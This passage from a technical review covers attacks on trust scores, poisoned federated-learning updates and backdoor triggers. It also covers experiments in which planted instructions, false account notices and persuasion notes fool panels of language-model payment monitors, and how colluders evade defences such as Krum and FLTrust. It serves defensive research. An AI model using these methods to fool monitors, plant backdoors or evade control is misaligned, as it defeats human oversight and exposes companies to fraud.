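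Meng and colleagues then had malicious nodes give false replies at random half of the time. They report that these nodes largely kept their trust, both in a simulation with 20 nodes and in a real network. This is surprising, because a node that does not recognise tests will also fail about half of them. The paper's formula averages the credit for past replies, so trust could stay above 0.8 only if false replies earned a credit of at least 0.6. The result therefore probably depends on how much the false replies differed from the correct ones. A node that completely reversed the rankings in half of its replies should end up with a trust score near 0.5.

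### Lying to some peers and not to others

A malicious node can also lie to only some of its peers. *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (2018) simulated a network of 15 nodes in which a single expert node always told some peers the truth and always lied to others. The study measured how much a third node, the target, would trust the liar. The target combined its six other peers' experience of the liar. In some runs, the target also tested the liar itself and always received truthful replies. The threshold was again 0.8.

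| | Truthful to four of the six peers | Truthful to three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Target relies on its peers' reports | Trust falls below 0.8 after about 15 days, then recovers | Trust falls below 0.8 after about 15 days and stays there |
| Target also runs its own tests | Trust settles between 0.81 and 0.82 | Trust moves back and forth around 0.8 |

The researchers repeated the attack in an IT company's network of 26 nodes and got similar results. When the liar deceived only two of the six peers and the target also ran its own tests, trust never fell below the threshold.

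The liar passed by only 0.01 or 0.02, so a slightly higher threshold would have excluded it. The more general problem is that the two deceived peers had conclusive evidence from their own tests, but averaging diluted it with four favourable reports. Giving every complaint more weight would solve this but would also make bad-mouthing more effective, because one malicious peer could then ruin an honest node's standing. *Evaluating the impact of intrusion sensitivity* suggests giving more weight to nodes with a proven ability to detect the type of attack in question, a compromise that improved security in simulations. A liar could respond by telling the truth to the experts and deceiving only the others.

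### The trust-chain proposal

Complaints would be easier to judge if nodes could inspect the evidence behind them. Kolokotronis and colleagues propose a "trust-chain", in which every node publishes its trust scores and the supporting evidence on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. A node may add the next block of entries only if it meets conditions that depend on its average credibility, computing power and stake. To control the ledger, an attacker would need a large share of the computing power and the stake, as well as most of the credible nodes. Kolokotronis and colleagues conclude that collusion is "highly unlikely".

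They offer neither a simulation nor a formal proof, and two of their formulas give colluders more room than the conclusion suggests. The first is for average credibility. It adds up the scores that all nodes give a node, including a score of 1 that the node gives itself, and divides by the number of nodes. Suppose four of ten nodes collude. They give each other 1 and the honest nodes 0. The honest nodes give each other 0.9 and, having caught several lies, give the colluders 0.3. The averages are:

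- for a colluder, (1 + 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.58;
- for an honest node, (1 + 5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.55.

The colluders have higher average trust scores than the honest nodes, even though they are a minority and every honest node distrusts them. The average affects only which nodes may add blocks to the ledger, since each node weights its peers' reports by its own experience of them. But the average is supposed to prevent dishonest nodes from adding blocks.

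The second formula sets how much stake a node earns for each outside address it scores. The node earns more the closer its score is to 0 or 1, whether or not the score is correct. An honest node that gives a harmless address 0.9 earns about 0.53, whereas a malicious node that scores the same address close to 0 earns almost 1.

To detect false reports, the proposal relies on tests that nodes cannot easily recognise. Li and colleagues had already attacked that assumption in 2016, and a ledger cannot make it hold. In the related framework of Pal and colleagues, the blockchain can prove that an interaction took place and that a particular participant rated it, but not that the rating is honest. A ledger would still help expose some of the selective liars described above, because anyone could later compare contradictory replies that a node had signed about the same event.

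### When bad advice becomes training data

The systems described so far use a peer's reply once, to decide one case. *Ataques de Envenenamento de Rótulos contra a Detecção de Zero-Day* (Siervo, Chessio and colleagues, 2026) studies a network whose nodes also learn from the replies. Each node runs several classifiers on the traffic between a drone and its control station. It asks a peer for advice when classifiers with similar records disagree, when none has a good enough record on this kind of traffic, or when the traffic looks unlike anything it has learned from. A peer that is also unsure passes the question on. The answer returns along the same route, and every node on that route adds it to its training data and rebuilds its model.

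In the experiment, the attacker compromised advisers in a three-node network and made them reverse their answers with a set probability. When the advisers reversed half of their answers, the classifiers within a node disagreed more often. When they reversed all of them, detection of new kinds of attack collapsed. Since disagreement is one reason to ask for advice, partial poisoning may also create opportunities for further poisoning.

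The receiving nodes accepted all advice as genuine, so the experiment does not show how well trust weighting would have protected them. It does show a limit of trust scores in any network that learns. A low score blocks a bad adviser's future advice but does not remove the false labels already in the node's training data. To remove their influence, the node would have to record which adviser supplied each label and retrain without that adviser's labels. Nodes also request advice where their own knowledge is weakest, so they are least able to detect false answers.

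### Test questions for AI monitors

The attackers in all these experiments followed a fixed plan, lying on set days, with a set probability or to a set group of peers. None watched its own trust score and adjusted its behaviour, although the formulas and thresholds are public and the calculation is easy. Even the tests in real networks used scripted attackers. The results are good evidence that trust scores catch faulty nodes and crude attackers, but weak evidence of how well they work against attackers who have studied the system.

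The formulas apply to AI monitors without change. The test questions work only if a monitor cannot tell a test from a real case, which may be harder to achieve with AI monitors than in intrusion detection. A language model reads the whole case, so it may respond to details that a rule engine ignores, such as an invented supplier or an e-mail thread with no history. An adversary who controls the model could also train it to look for such details.

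The operator can more easily control how the tests reach the monitors. In Zanolini's payment panel, the gateway sends every monitor an identical copy of each payment. If the operator sends tests through the same gateway, colluding monitors learn nothing by comparing the messages they receive. Sending one test for every nine real payments adds about 11% to the number of model calls.

Real cases make the most convincing tests. Fung and colleagues allow a node to replay past intrusions, and to score replies to real requests once an administrator has established the truth. Both methods have drawbacks in a payment network. A replayed fraud is useless as a test if the fraudster's account is already on the shared list, because every monitor will look it up. Scoring replies to real requests avoids this problem, but a fraud may be discovered only after weeks. If an attacker has taken over the monitor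 in the meantime, the score reflects its behavior before the takeover, and a forgetting factor can't correct for this because there is no newer evidence to favor.

Tests also reveal little about fooled monitors, because a sound monitor can pass them all and still obey an instruction hidden in a forged invoice. An operator can add known attack texts to the tests, but a good score then shows only that the monitor resists those texts.

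## Experiments with poisoned model updates

A node that learns from false advice at first damages only its own model. If nodes share model weights instead, one corrupted node can change the detector they all use.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the usual way of sharing weights, federated learning. Each round has three steps:

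1. A server sends the current model to the nodes.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data and returns an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
3. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

Federated learning lets companies train a shared intrusion detector without showing each other their traffic. The original rule for combining updates, federated averaging (FedAvg), weights each node's update by its number of training examples. A malicious node can exaggerate that number, so *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives every node equal weight.

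### How one node in ten can take over the average

Take a single weight in a model that ten nodes train. Nine honest nodes want to change it by *h*, and an attacker who controls the tenth wants to change it by *d*. If the attacker simply submits *d*, the average is 0.9*h* + 0.1*d*, which includes only a tenth of the intended change. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, the average becomes

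(9*h* + 10*d*) / 10 = 0.9*h* + *d*.

If one of ten equally weighted nodes sends 10*d*, averaging the updates moves the model by *d*, the change the attacker wants. The model also keeps 90% of *h*, the honest nodes' average update, so it goes on improving at its ordinary task. An attacker that can estimate *h* could instead send 10*d* − 9*h*, which cancels the honest updates and leaves exactly *d*. Unequal weights do not prevent this, because a node with 5% of the weight can multiply its update by 20. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine node.

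The attacker often tries to plant a backdoor in the shared model. It adds a trigger, such as a shift in certain traffic measurements, to some of its training examples and labels them harmless. The attack success rate is the fraction of test cases with the trigger that the shared model classifies as the attacker wants. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals little.

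Attackers don't need to multiply their updates if few honest nodes have data on the case they are targeting. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest nodes, each holding examples of a single digit, so only one had any 1s. The attackers held images of 1s labelled as 7s. One attacker made the model classify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90% to 89%. Attackers could just as easily make a shared model mislabel a type of intrusion that only one company has encountered.

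### Four defences and their weak points

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that adopts a single update per round. To tolerate up to *f* malicious nodes out of *n*, the server adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. An update ten times as long as the others is far from all of them, so the server does not pick it. The rule needs at least 2*f* + 3 nodes, two more than a majority vote on a factual check needs.

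Colluding nodes can exploit Krum by sending identical updates. With nine nodes, three of them malicious, Krum adds up each update's distances to its four nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. A malicious update has two copies at distance zero, so only two distances add to its total, compared with four for an honest update. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that under certain conditions Krum will choose such copies even when they point in the opposite direction from the honest average. A lone attacker can also succeed by keeping its update close to the others. In a ten-node experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum picked the one malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds.

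The trimmed mean treats each weight separately. The server sorts the nodes' proposed values, discards the *k* highest and the *k* lowest, and averages the rest. This removes extreme values, but malicious nodes can still shift the result. In an example from *Fall of Empires*, three honest nodes propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious nodes propose −4 and −2. With *k* = 2, the server discards both malicious values but also the two highest honest ones. Only −0.1 remains, so the weight moves in the opposite direction from the honest average. An attacker can repeat this for every weight in every round.

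FoolsGold, a defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, looks for fake identities that work towards the same goal. The server adds up each node's updates over all rounds and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A node's influence is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other node, followed by rescaling. Adding fakes therefore makes them easier to detect, and FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fakes against ten honest nodes. It performs worst against a single attacker, because no other node sends similar updates. In one single-attacker test, on network intrusion data, it mistakenly penalised an honest node.

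Colluding nodes that know the rule can also disguise their similarity. Suppose two of them want the change *a*. One sends *a* + *z* and the other sends *a* − *z*, where *z* is noise at right angles to *a* and of the same length. The updates still add up to 2*a* because the noise cancels, but their similarity is zero. FoolsGold can make this harder by comparing only the weights that matter most to the model's output.

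All three rules compare the nodes only with each other. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small, clean reference dataset of its own. In each round the server trains on this data to get a reference update *g*₀, and compares each node's update *g*ᵢ with it:

trust(*i*) = max(0, cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*₀)),

combined update = Σ trust(*i*) × (‖*g*₀‖ / ‖*g*ᵢ‖) × *g*ᵢ / Σ trust(*i*).

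The first formula gives no weight to an update that points away from the reference, and a weight of 0.5 to one at an angle of 60°. The ratio of lengths in the second formula rescales every update to the length of the reference, so multiplying an update by ten has no effect. Unlike the trust scores in collaborative intrusion detection, these weights depend on the current update and not on past behaviour.

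With fewer than 100 reference examples and 60% of nodes colluding, FLTrust still trained a digit classifier with an error rate of 4%, the same as FedAvg without an attack. The attackers had optimised their updates against FLTrust, but they were trying to push the model backwards, which conflicts with passing the cosine test. A backdoor update does not have to point away from the reference. Suppose eight honest updates match the reference exactly, and two malicious nodes send the same update plus a backdoor component of equal length at right angles to it. The malicious updates each get a trust score of 0.71, and the backdoor component of the combined update is about 0.11 times the length of an honest update. Under plain averaging it would be 0.20 times, so FLTrust roughly halves the attackers' influence in each round but does not remove it.

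### A stricter test on intrusion data

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested how well such defences protect an intrusion detector. Ten nodes, two of them malicious, trained a small neural network on unevenly divided data. The malicious nodes reversed the signs of their updates to damage the model generally. They also planted a backdoor by adding a fixed amount, the trigger strength, to the first few traffic features and labelling the result as benign. The server held at least 1,024 reference samples, none from the nodes' data. Tusar and Sazid ran each configuration with six random seeds.

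They compared FedAvg and FLTrust with their own method, RepGuard. It trains a reference model on the server's data and scores each node's model by its accuracy on that data and by how closely its internal features and outputs match the reference model's. The server keeps the best six of the ten nodes and mixes their updates with its own. At a trigger strength of 5, the backdoor succeeded at these rates:

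| Dataset | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 33% | about 100% | about 100% |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | almost 100% | 59% | 57% |

The defences made no difference to the backdoor on the first dataset. On the second, FedAvg seems safer only because it produced a weaker classifier, which also learned the backdoor poorly. Trust helped on the third dataset, where harmless traffic makes up 96% of the data. A variant, RepGuard+, lowered the backdoor's success rate to 40% on that dataset, but its lead over FLTrust could be due to chance. Tusar and Sazid did not establish why this dataset differs.

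On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the defences protected ordinary detection. Macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, rose from 0.30 under FedAvg to 0.63 under FLTrust and 0.68 under RepGuard. Nearly every triggered intrusion still got through, so an operator who looked only at macro-F1 would have wrongly concluded that the defences worked.

Tusar and Sazid then varied only the trigger strength. At 0.5, the backdoor succeeded in 40% of cases under FedAvg, 23% under FLTrust and 10% under RepGuard. At strengths of 2 and above, it succeeded almost every time under all three. The defences can therefore force an attacker to use a larger trigger, which may be easier to notice in the traffic. At a strength of 1, RepGuard had its clearest advantage when the nodes' data differed most. The backdoor then succeeded in 48% of cases under RepGuard, 86% under FLTrust and 100% under FedAvg.

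### How earlier tests overstated robustness

In another test, RepGuard received the attacker's exact trigger. The server added it to reference samples and lowered the trust of any node whose model then changed its verdict to benign. Backdoor success fell from 0.49 to 0.12, with no loss of detection quality. A real defender rarely knows the trigger in advance, but Tusar and Sazid report that earlier evaluations of such defences often assumed the defender did. Much of the robustness in those evaluations may have come from knowing the trigger, not from the trust scores.

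They list several other problems, including some in an earlier version of their own work. Some researchers scaled the features using the whole dataset, so information from the test data leaked into training. Some took the server's reference set from the nodes' own data, which makes honest nodes match the reference better than they would in practice. Others used attackers who made no real effort to evade the defence.

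Many studies also reported only one run, but results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 31 percentage points in some tests. RepGuard's success rate for the most unevenly divided data was 36% with three seeds and 48% with six. An apparently large advantage on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 also shrank and lost statistical significance.

Other errors make attacks look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that cannot occur in its normalised images. Correcting this made the attack much less effective.

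The stricter test was limited to one small network, one kind of trigger and only three to five rounds of training. Its adaptive attacker, which tried to keep its model's internal features normal on clean data, did no better against RepGuard than the standard attacker, but Tusar and Sazid note that newer attacks are stronger.

### A study in which FLTrust worked

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) reported much better results for FLTrust. They started with an image model that already recognised ten kinds of sketch with 97.5% accuracy. Ten nodes then trained only its last layer, about 1% of its weights, for 50 rounds. Malicious nodes added a 32-pixel white patch to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images "donut". The server's reference set contained 100 images of each kind.

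| Malicious nodes | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

The experiments included no runs with between five and ten malicious nodes, so the defence could start to fail anywhere in that range. FLTrust also never excluded a node completely. With five malicious nodes, it cut their share of the average from 50% to 27%, and the backdoor was still growing slowly when training ended.

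The difference in attack strength probably explains much of the disagreement with Tusar and Sazid. Even without a defence, three malicious nodes in the sketch study reached only 22% success, whereas two in the intrusion study reached 95% on the first dataset. The attackers in the sketch study could not train the model's earlier layers to detect the patch, because those layers were frozen, and they did not scale their updates or adapt them to FLTrust. FLTrust also helped in Tusar and Sazid's experiment when they used their weakest trigger, though less.

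How much the model has already learned may also matter. The sketch model had little left to learn, so the backdoor probably made up a large part of each malicious update. Trust scores were about 0.2 for nodes planting the backdoor and 0.4 for honest ones, which fits this explanation. When a model is still learning its basic task, its updates consist largely of ordinary learning, which can hide a backdoor from a cosine test.

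Leakage does not explain the disagreement, because both studies kept the reference set separate from the nodes' data. The quality of the reference data is a more plausible cause. Perifanis and Pavlidis had equal numbers of every class and took the reference images from the same source as their test images, which they acknowledge favours FLTrust. Intrusion data can be very uneven, and one attack type in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 has only five examples. But trust helped Tusar and Sazid on that same dataset, so uneven reference data cannot be the whole explanation.

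Neither study varied all these factors in one experiment, and Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration only once. A good next test would repeat the sketch experiment with a stronger trigger and all layers trainable.

The results also show that the number of malicious nodes can be a poor measure of risk. In a separate attack, malicious nodes labelled all their circles as donuts. Five malicious nodes had no effect under FedAvg because they held only 21% of the circles. In another run, three malicious nodes held 64% of the circles and made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles. FLTrust reduced this error rate to 0.8%.

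### Colluding nodes and divided triggers

An attacker with several nodes can divide a trigger among them, so that each node trains on one piece. Earlier studies reported that such a distributed backdoor is stronger and harder to detect than one planted by a single attacker with the full trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK* that the distributed attacks in these comparisons not only divided the trigger but also used more attackers. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared a divided trigger with the full trigger while keeping the attackers the same.

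They made that comparison in 875 training runs on image classifiers. Using several attackers instead of one, all with the same full trigger, raised the success rate in every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. In one setting, a single attacker who submitted four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers who submitted one each. Limits on fake identities therefore help protect a shared model, but a network should also limit how much one node can contribute over time.

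Dividing the trigger changes what the model learns. A model trained on pieces typically responded to its most effective single piece 86% as often as to the full trigger, compared with 19% for a model trained on the full trigger. Testing a repaired model only with the full trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works, although this did not happen in Lian and colleagues' repair tests.

The divided trigger did not get past filters more easily. Under FLTrust, the full trigger succeeded in 21% of cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the divided one in 7%. On two simpler datasets, both succeeded in less than 3% of cases. Because the nodes in these tests trained every layer, the results suggest that FLTrust can contain a small trigger even without frozen layers. However, only four of the 100 nodes were malicious, a much smaller share than in the other two studies.

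### No single filter stops every attack

Dao and colleagues compared defences when an attacker controlled ten of 100 nodes and used a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. In one version, malicious nodes sent unscaled updates whenever the server happened to select them over 300 rounds. In the other, they all sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The backdoor success rates were:

| Defence | Repeated, unscaled updates | One round, enlarged updates |
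|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58% | 99% |
| Krum | 5% | 76% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 1% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 100% |

The trimmed mean removes enlarged updates because they are extreme, but it lets small repeated ones through. Krum stops the small repeated updates but accepts the enlarged ones, because they resemble each other and so look like close neighbours. These results also depend on the data. Krum stopped both attacks when the data was a set of handwritten characters. Dao and colleagues did not test FLTrust in these comparisons. They assume that the server has no clean data, since federated learning is meant to keep data with the nodes.

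Attacks that optimise the trigger are harder to stop. One of them, IBA, reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 under all four rules in the table. Its trigger could fool the model on up to 60% of test images before any poisoning had begun. In those cases the model is like a monitor that has been fooled rather than compromised, so filtering updates cannot prevent the errors.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, assumed an even stronger attacker, who knows the defence and sees all honest updates before sending its own. This attacker defeated each individual defence they tested, using between one and four malicious nodes out of 20. Filters catch updates that differ greatly from the rest, so the attacker keeps its updates just within the filters' limits. Retraining the finished model on clean data removes weak backdoors, so against that defence the attacker strengthens the backdoor.

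Combining a filter with retraining leaves attackers less room. Three such combinations withstood eight malicious nodes out of 20, although the backdoor still worked on up to about a third of triggered images. Combining two filters is less useful. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh suggest adding a version of Krum to FoolsGold to catch lone attackers, but a lone attacker could defeat Krum in Fenaux and colleagues' tests.

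### Sharing the weights of AI monitors

Averaging works the same way on a language model's weights as on an intrusion detector's, but the models in these experiments classified images and network traffic. Companies that fine-tune a monitor together might train only a small part of it, which would resemble the sketch study. That is a reason for some optimism about FLTrust, but a language model could recognise a trigger in text much more easily than the frozen image model could recognise a white patch. None of these aggregation rules applies to shared memory notes or written detection rules, because a server cannot average them.

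Like the filter that discards extreme scores, these defences can suppress an honest node's discovery. If one company trains its monitor on a new kind of invoice fraud, Krum is unlikely to choose its update, and the trimmed mean may discard the values that help detect the fraud. FLTrust will give the update less weight if the reference set contains no such fraud. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh found that when nodes held very different data, a version of Krum removed honest nodes because their updates varied more than the attackers' did. People could reduce this risk by verifying examples of the new fraud and adding them to the reference set before the next round.

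The defences also conflict with privacy. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, protects the companies' data by letting the server compute the sum of the updates without revealing any single one, but all four defences need the individual updates. A network that uses secure aggregation can still test the finished model on reference payments, but the test will find a backdoor only if one of those payments contains the trigger.

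## Experiments on panels of AI monitors under attack

Most experiments so far have been attacks on traffic classifiers, image models or simulated detectors. In an October 2026 study, Zanolini attacked panels of language models as they checked payments, and recorded which models failed together.

### The payment panel

The twelve monitors of the main panel run on four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each monitor compares the proposed payee, account, amount and reference with a single source (the invoice e-mail, the vendor record or the supplier's portal), which is enough on its own to decide. The monitors are instructed to compare field by field and to treat everything they read as data, not as orders.

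Zanolini used three classes of attack, alone or combined:

- Forged evidence changes the account or amount in one source. Only the four monitors that read this source see it.
- Planted instructions and false notices are text added to one source, which again reaches four monitors.
- Persuasion is a note in the agent's justification for the payment, which all twelve monitors read.

Nearly every attack ran with two goals, to get a fraud approved and to get a correct payment blocked. The pilot tried 54 attacks on 20 payments per goal, which with 40 unattacked payments made 2,200 cases. The confirmation tried 84 attacks on new payments, with 6,560 cases in total. Zanolini pre-registered both, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before querying any model. Without an attack, no monitor approved any of 20 plain frauds or rejected more than three of 20 correct payments.

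The pilot's main hypothesis failed. When all the groups that an attack could fool were put on a single list, two of them together included the whole panel, which in theory means that no rule can be both safe and live. But an attack could only make those two groups block correct payments, not approve frauds. Zanolini therefore kept a separate list for each kind of error, and the confirmation tested that approach.

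### Missed threats stayed with one source

In both studies, the largest groups of monitors that approved a fraud were exactly the groups that read each source. In 99.9% of the confirmation study's 3,120 fraud cases, any wrong approvals came only from monitors that read the same source.

Part of this result follows from the design, since a forged invoice cannot mislead a monitor that never sees it. The persuasion results are more informative, because persuasion reached all twelve monitors and could have fooled readers of different sources at once. In the pilot, persuasion alone led monitors to approve a fraud in one of 4,320 verdicts. The confirmation used a stronger attacker, but no note made its target approve more than 8.3% of the frauds in the attacker's own trials.

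Text did mislead monitors when it appeared in the evidence itself. In the pilot, a false notice that the supplier's account had changed made the Qwen monitor reading it approve 48% of frauds. Llama approved 45%, Gemma 33% and Ministral 1%.

Zanolini then gave 340 of the pilot's cases, with the attacks unchanged, to several larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. Zanolini did not pre-register these runs. Opus and Astra agreed on all 1,020 verdicts, and each was wrong exactly when its own source contained forged data. Argon differed from them once. A second frontier model that reads the same forged invoice therefore adds no protection, even if it comes from another company. DeepSeek was also vulnerable to the false notice of an account change, approving 22 of the 52 frauds for which it read one.

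### False alarms followed obedience to planted notes

Blocking correct payments was much easier. In both studies, the most effective single attacks could turn eight to ten of the twelve monitors against a correct payment, including readers of all three sources.

The confirmation included 38 persuasion notes, each aimed at one or two of the models. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments, whichever model the note was meant for. Seventeen of them did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, the smallest of the four. Zanolini had predicted that false alarms would depend more on the model family than on the source, but the prediction failed because the same note often worked on several families. False alarms depended instead on how readily each model followed instructions in the material it was checking.

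The larger models differed in the same way. On the 340 common cases, attacks written for the small models blocked these shares of correct payments:

| Model | Persuasion only | All attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, Astra and Argon | 0% | 12% |

The 12% for the three closed models comes almost entirely from forged evidence, which a model cannot prevent by resisting instructions. DeepSeek did about as badly as Qwen although it is a far larger model, so size is a poor guide to how well a model will do. Switching on DeepSeek's reasoning helped against one attack and hurt against another. Persuasion blocked none of 39 correct payments, down from 14, but the false account notice got all 15 frauds approved, up from four. These samples are small, but they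 suggest that an operator should repeat the tests after changing any setting.

Attacks written for other models might understate the danger to Opus, so Zanolini also tailored attacks to it. The first series did not succeed in any of 640 verdicts on new payments. A second series got no fraud approved but caused 11 correct payments to be blocked, all with the same text in the invoice e-mail. That text contained no instruction but accidentally made the e-mail look tampered with.

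In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the e-mail contained this apparent trace of tampering, 7% when it contained a milder security warning and none when it contained a neutral line. In every rejection, Opus reported that all four fields matched but distrusted the evidence. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none of the same payments. Opus's suspicion is reasonable, but an attacker who can add a line to an invoice could use it to hold up correct payments. This would affect only monitors that read the suspicious source.

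Persuasion has a simpler remedy, which is to hide the agent's justification from the monitors. Zanolini did this with a copy of the twelve-monitor panel and repeated the persuasion attacks. The false alarm rate stayed within five percentage points of its level without an attack. Hiding the justification had to help, because it also hides the persuasive note, but the result confirms that persuasion reached the monitors through that field. This remedy does not protect against text planted in the sources.

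### Counting sources instead of votes

In the main panel, a forged source can give a fraud four approvals, one from each model that reads the source. A rule that counts all monitors equally needs a threshold of at least five to stop the fraud. But the most effective blocking attacks left a correct payment with two to four approvals, so no threshold under such a rule can stop the fraud and still let the correct payment through.

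Zanolini's alternative is the kernel rule for this panel, which is to pay once the approving monitors have read at least two different sources.

To compare the rules fairly, Zanolini used half of the confirmation's attacks to set thresholds and weights, allowing at most 1% of frauds through, and tested the rules on the other half:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
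| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number (5 of 12) | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

The percentages of blocked payments are averages over the attacks in the test, so they do not predict how often a company would block its own suppliers. The order of the rules is more informative. The two-source rule led the weighted vote by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). When Zanolini kept all the attacks on one model family out of the training data, the lead shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points. In three of four such tests, it fell below the protocol's five-point threshold for a meaningful difference.

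The weighted vote is a form of trust weighting that weights each monitor by its accuracy. The record used to set the weights included labelled attacks similar to those in the test, an advantage that real networks often lack. The weighted vote came much closer to the two-source rule than the unweighted votes did, but it was fragile. When an attacker could choose the most damaging of the 84 attacks for each rule, the weighted vote blocked 60% of correct payments, the two-source rule 10%, and a majority vote 100%. None of the three approved a fraud under the attacks chosen against it.

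The two-source rule can still fail if a forged source fools its readers and one other monitor happens to make a mistake. This accounts for the 0.1% of frauds that passed in the table. Zanolini tried requiring two approvals from outside any single source's group of readers. No fraud passed, but the share of correct payments blocked rose to 13.2%.

How much the rule helps also depends on the panel. When Opus and Astra read all three sources, every rule that required two sources but not all three made no errors, because forged evidence was the only attack that worked. With three DeepSeek monitors, one per source, even the best rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because a persuasive note could get all three monitors to reject a payment, leaving no approvals to count. Counting sources is most useful when only some monitors obey planted notes.

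Pandey and colleagues tested a related design, in which an agent reads each source separately and pays only if it has enough independent evidence for every field. A planted instruction fooled four of five current models, and an unprotected agent then made the fraudulent payment in most of the attacks, while the protected agent made it in none. But the same model reads every source, and Pandey and colleagues warn that a fault in that model could corrupt all the evidence at once.

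### The worst-case test that failed

Zanolini also tested whether any rule could be both safe and live against every measured attack. Such a rule requires the cross-cover condition, which held in the pilot but failed in the confirmation because of one persuasive note written to fool Gemma.

The note made ten of the twelve monitors reject correct payments at least half of the time. Only the Qwen and Gemma monitors that read the invoice still usually approved them. A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, and no rule can distinguish that fraud from a correct payment attacked with the note. Zanolini therefore reports the study's worst-case result as negative under the criteria fixed in advance.

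The result rules out a guarantee, but the two-source rule would still have let most of the affected payments through. A monitor counts as fooled if the note works on at least half of the payments. Six of the monitors reading the vendor record or the portal still approved between 35% and 50% of the time, and an approval from any one of them would have been enough. If their verdicts were independent, all six would reject only about one payment in twenty. A more effective note could get even more payments approved.

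Adding a rule engine that checks the vendor record and is unaffected by notes fixed the failure. Under the same note, the two invoice readers and the engine approved, and together they had read two sources. The condition held for all the measured attacks and in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. With this panel, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best weighted vote. Zanolini had specified the larger panel before the confirmation began, so the repair was not fitted to the failure.

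One rule engine is not enough if an attacker forges the vendor record and also persuades every language model, because no monitor then approves the correct payment. To guarantee that correct payments pass when an attacker can persuade every model and forge *b* records, a panel needs 2*b* + 1 monitors that nobody can persuade, each with an independent record, which means three such monitors for one forged record.

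Three rule engines with three structured records would therefore solve the payment task without language models, as Zanolini concedes. The case for language models depends on the other work that monitors do. Someone has to read an invoice e-mail before its contents can be put into fixed fields, and a program that compares account numbers cannot tell whether a contract clause is acceptable or whether a code change matches its description.

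The list of groups that can fail together is also never complete. When Zanolini replayed 18 persuasion notes from the pilot on new payments, one note fooled a group of monitors that no attack in the confirmation had fooled together. By luck, the remaining monitors had read all three sources, so the two-source rule could still approve.

### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Language models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

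This agreement was only two to seven percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about eight points higher for models that shared an architecture. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

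Later work on model judges, which grade other models' answers, found similar results. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the average error correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each consisted of judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. On one dataset, the panel was right only 78% of the time, compared with 84% for the best single judge.

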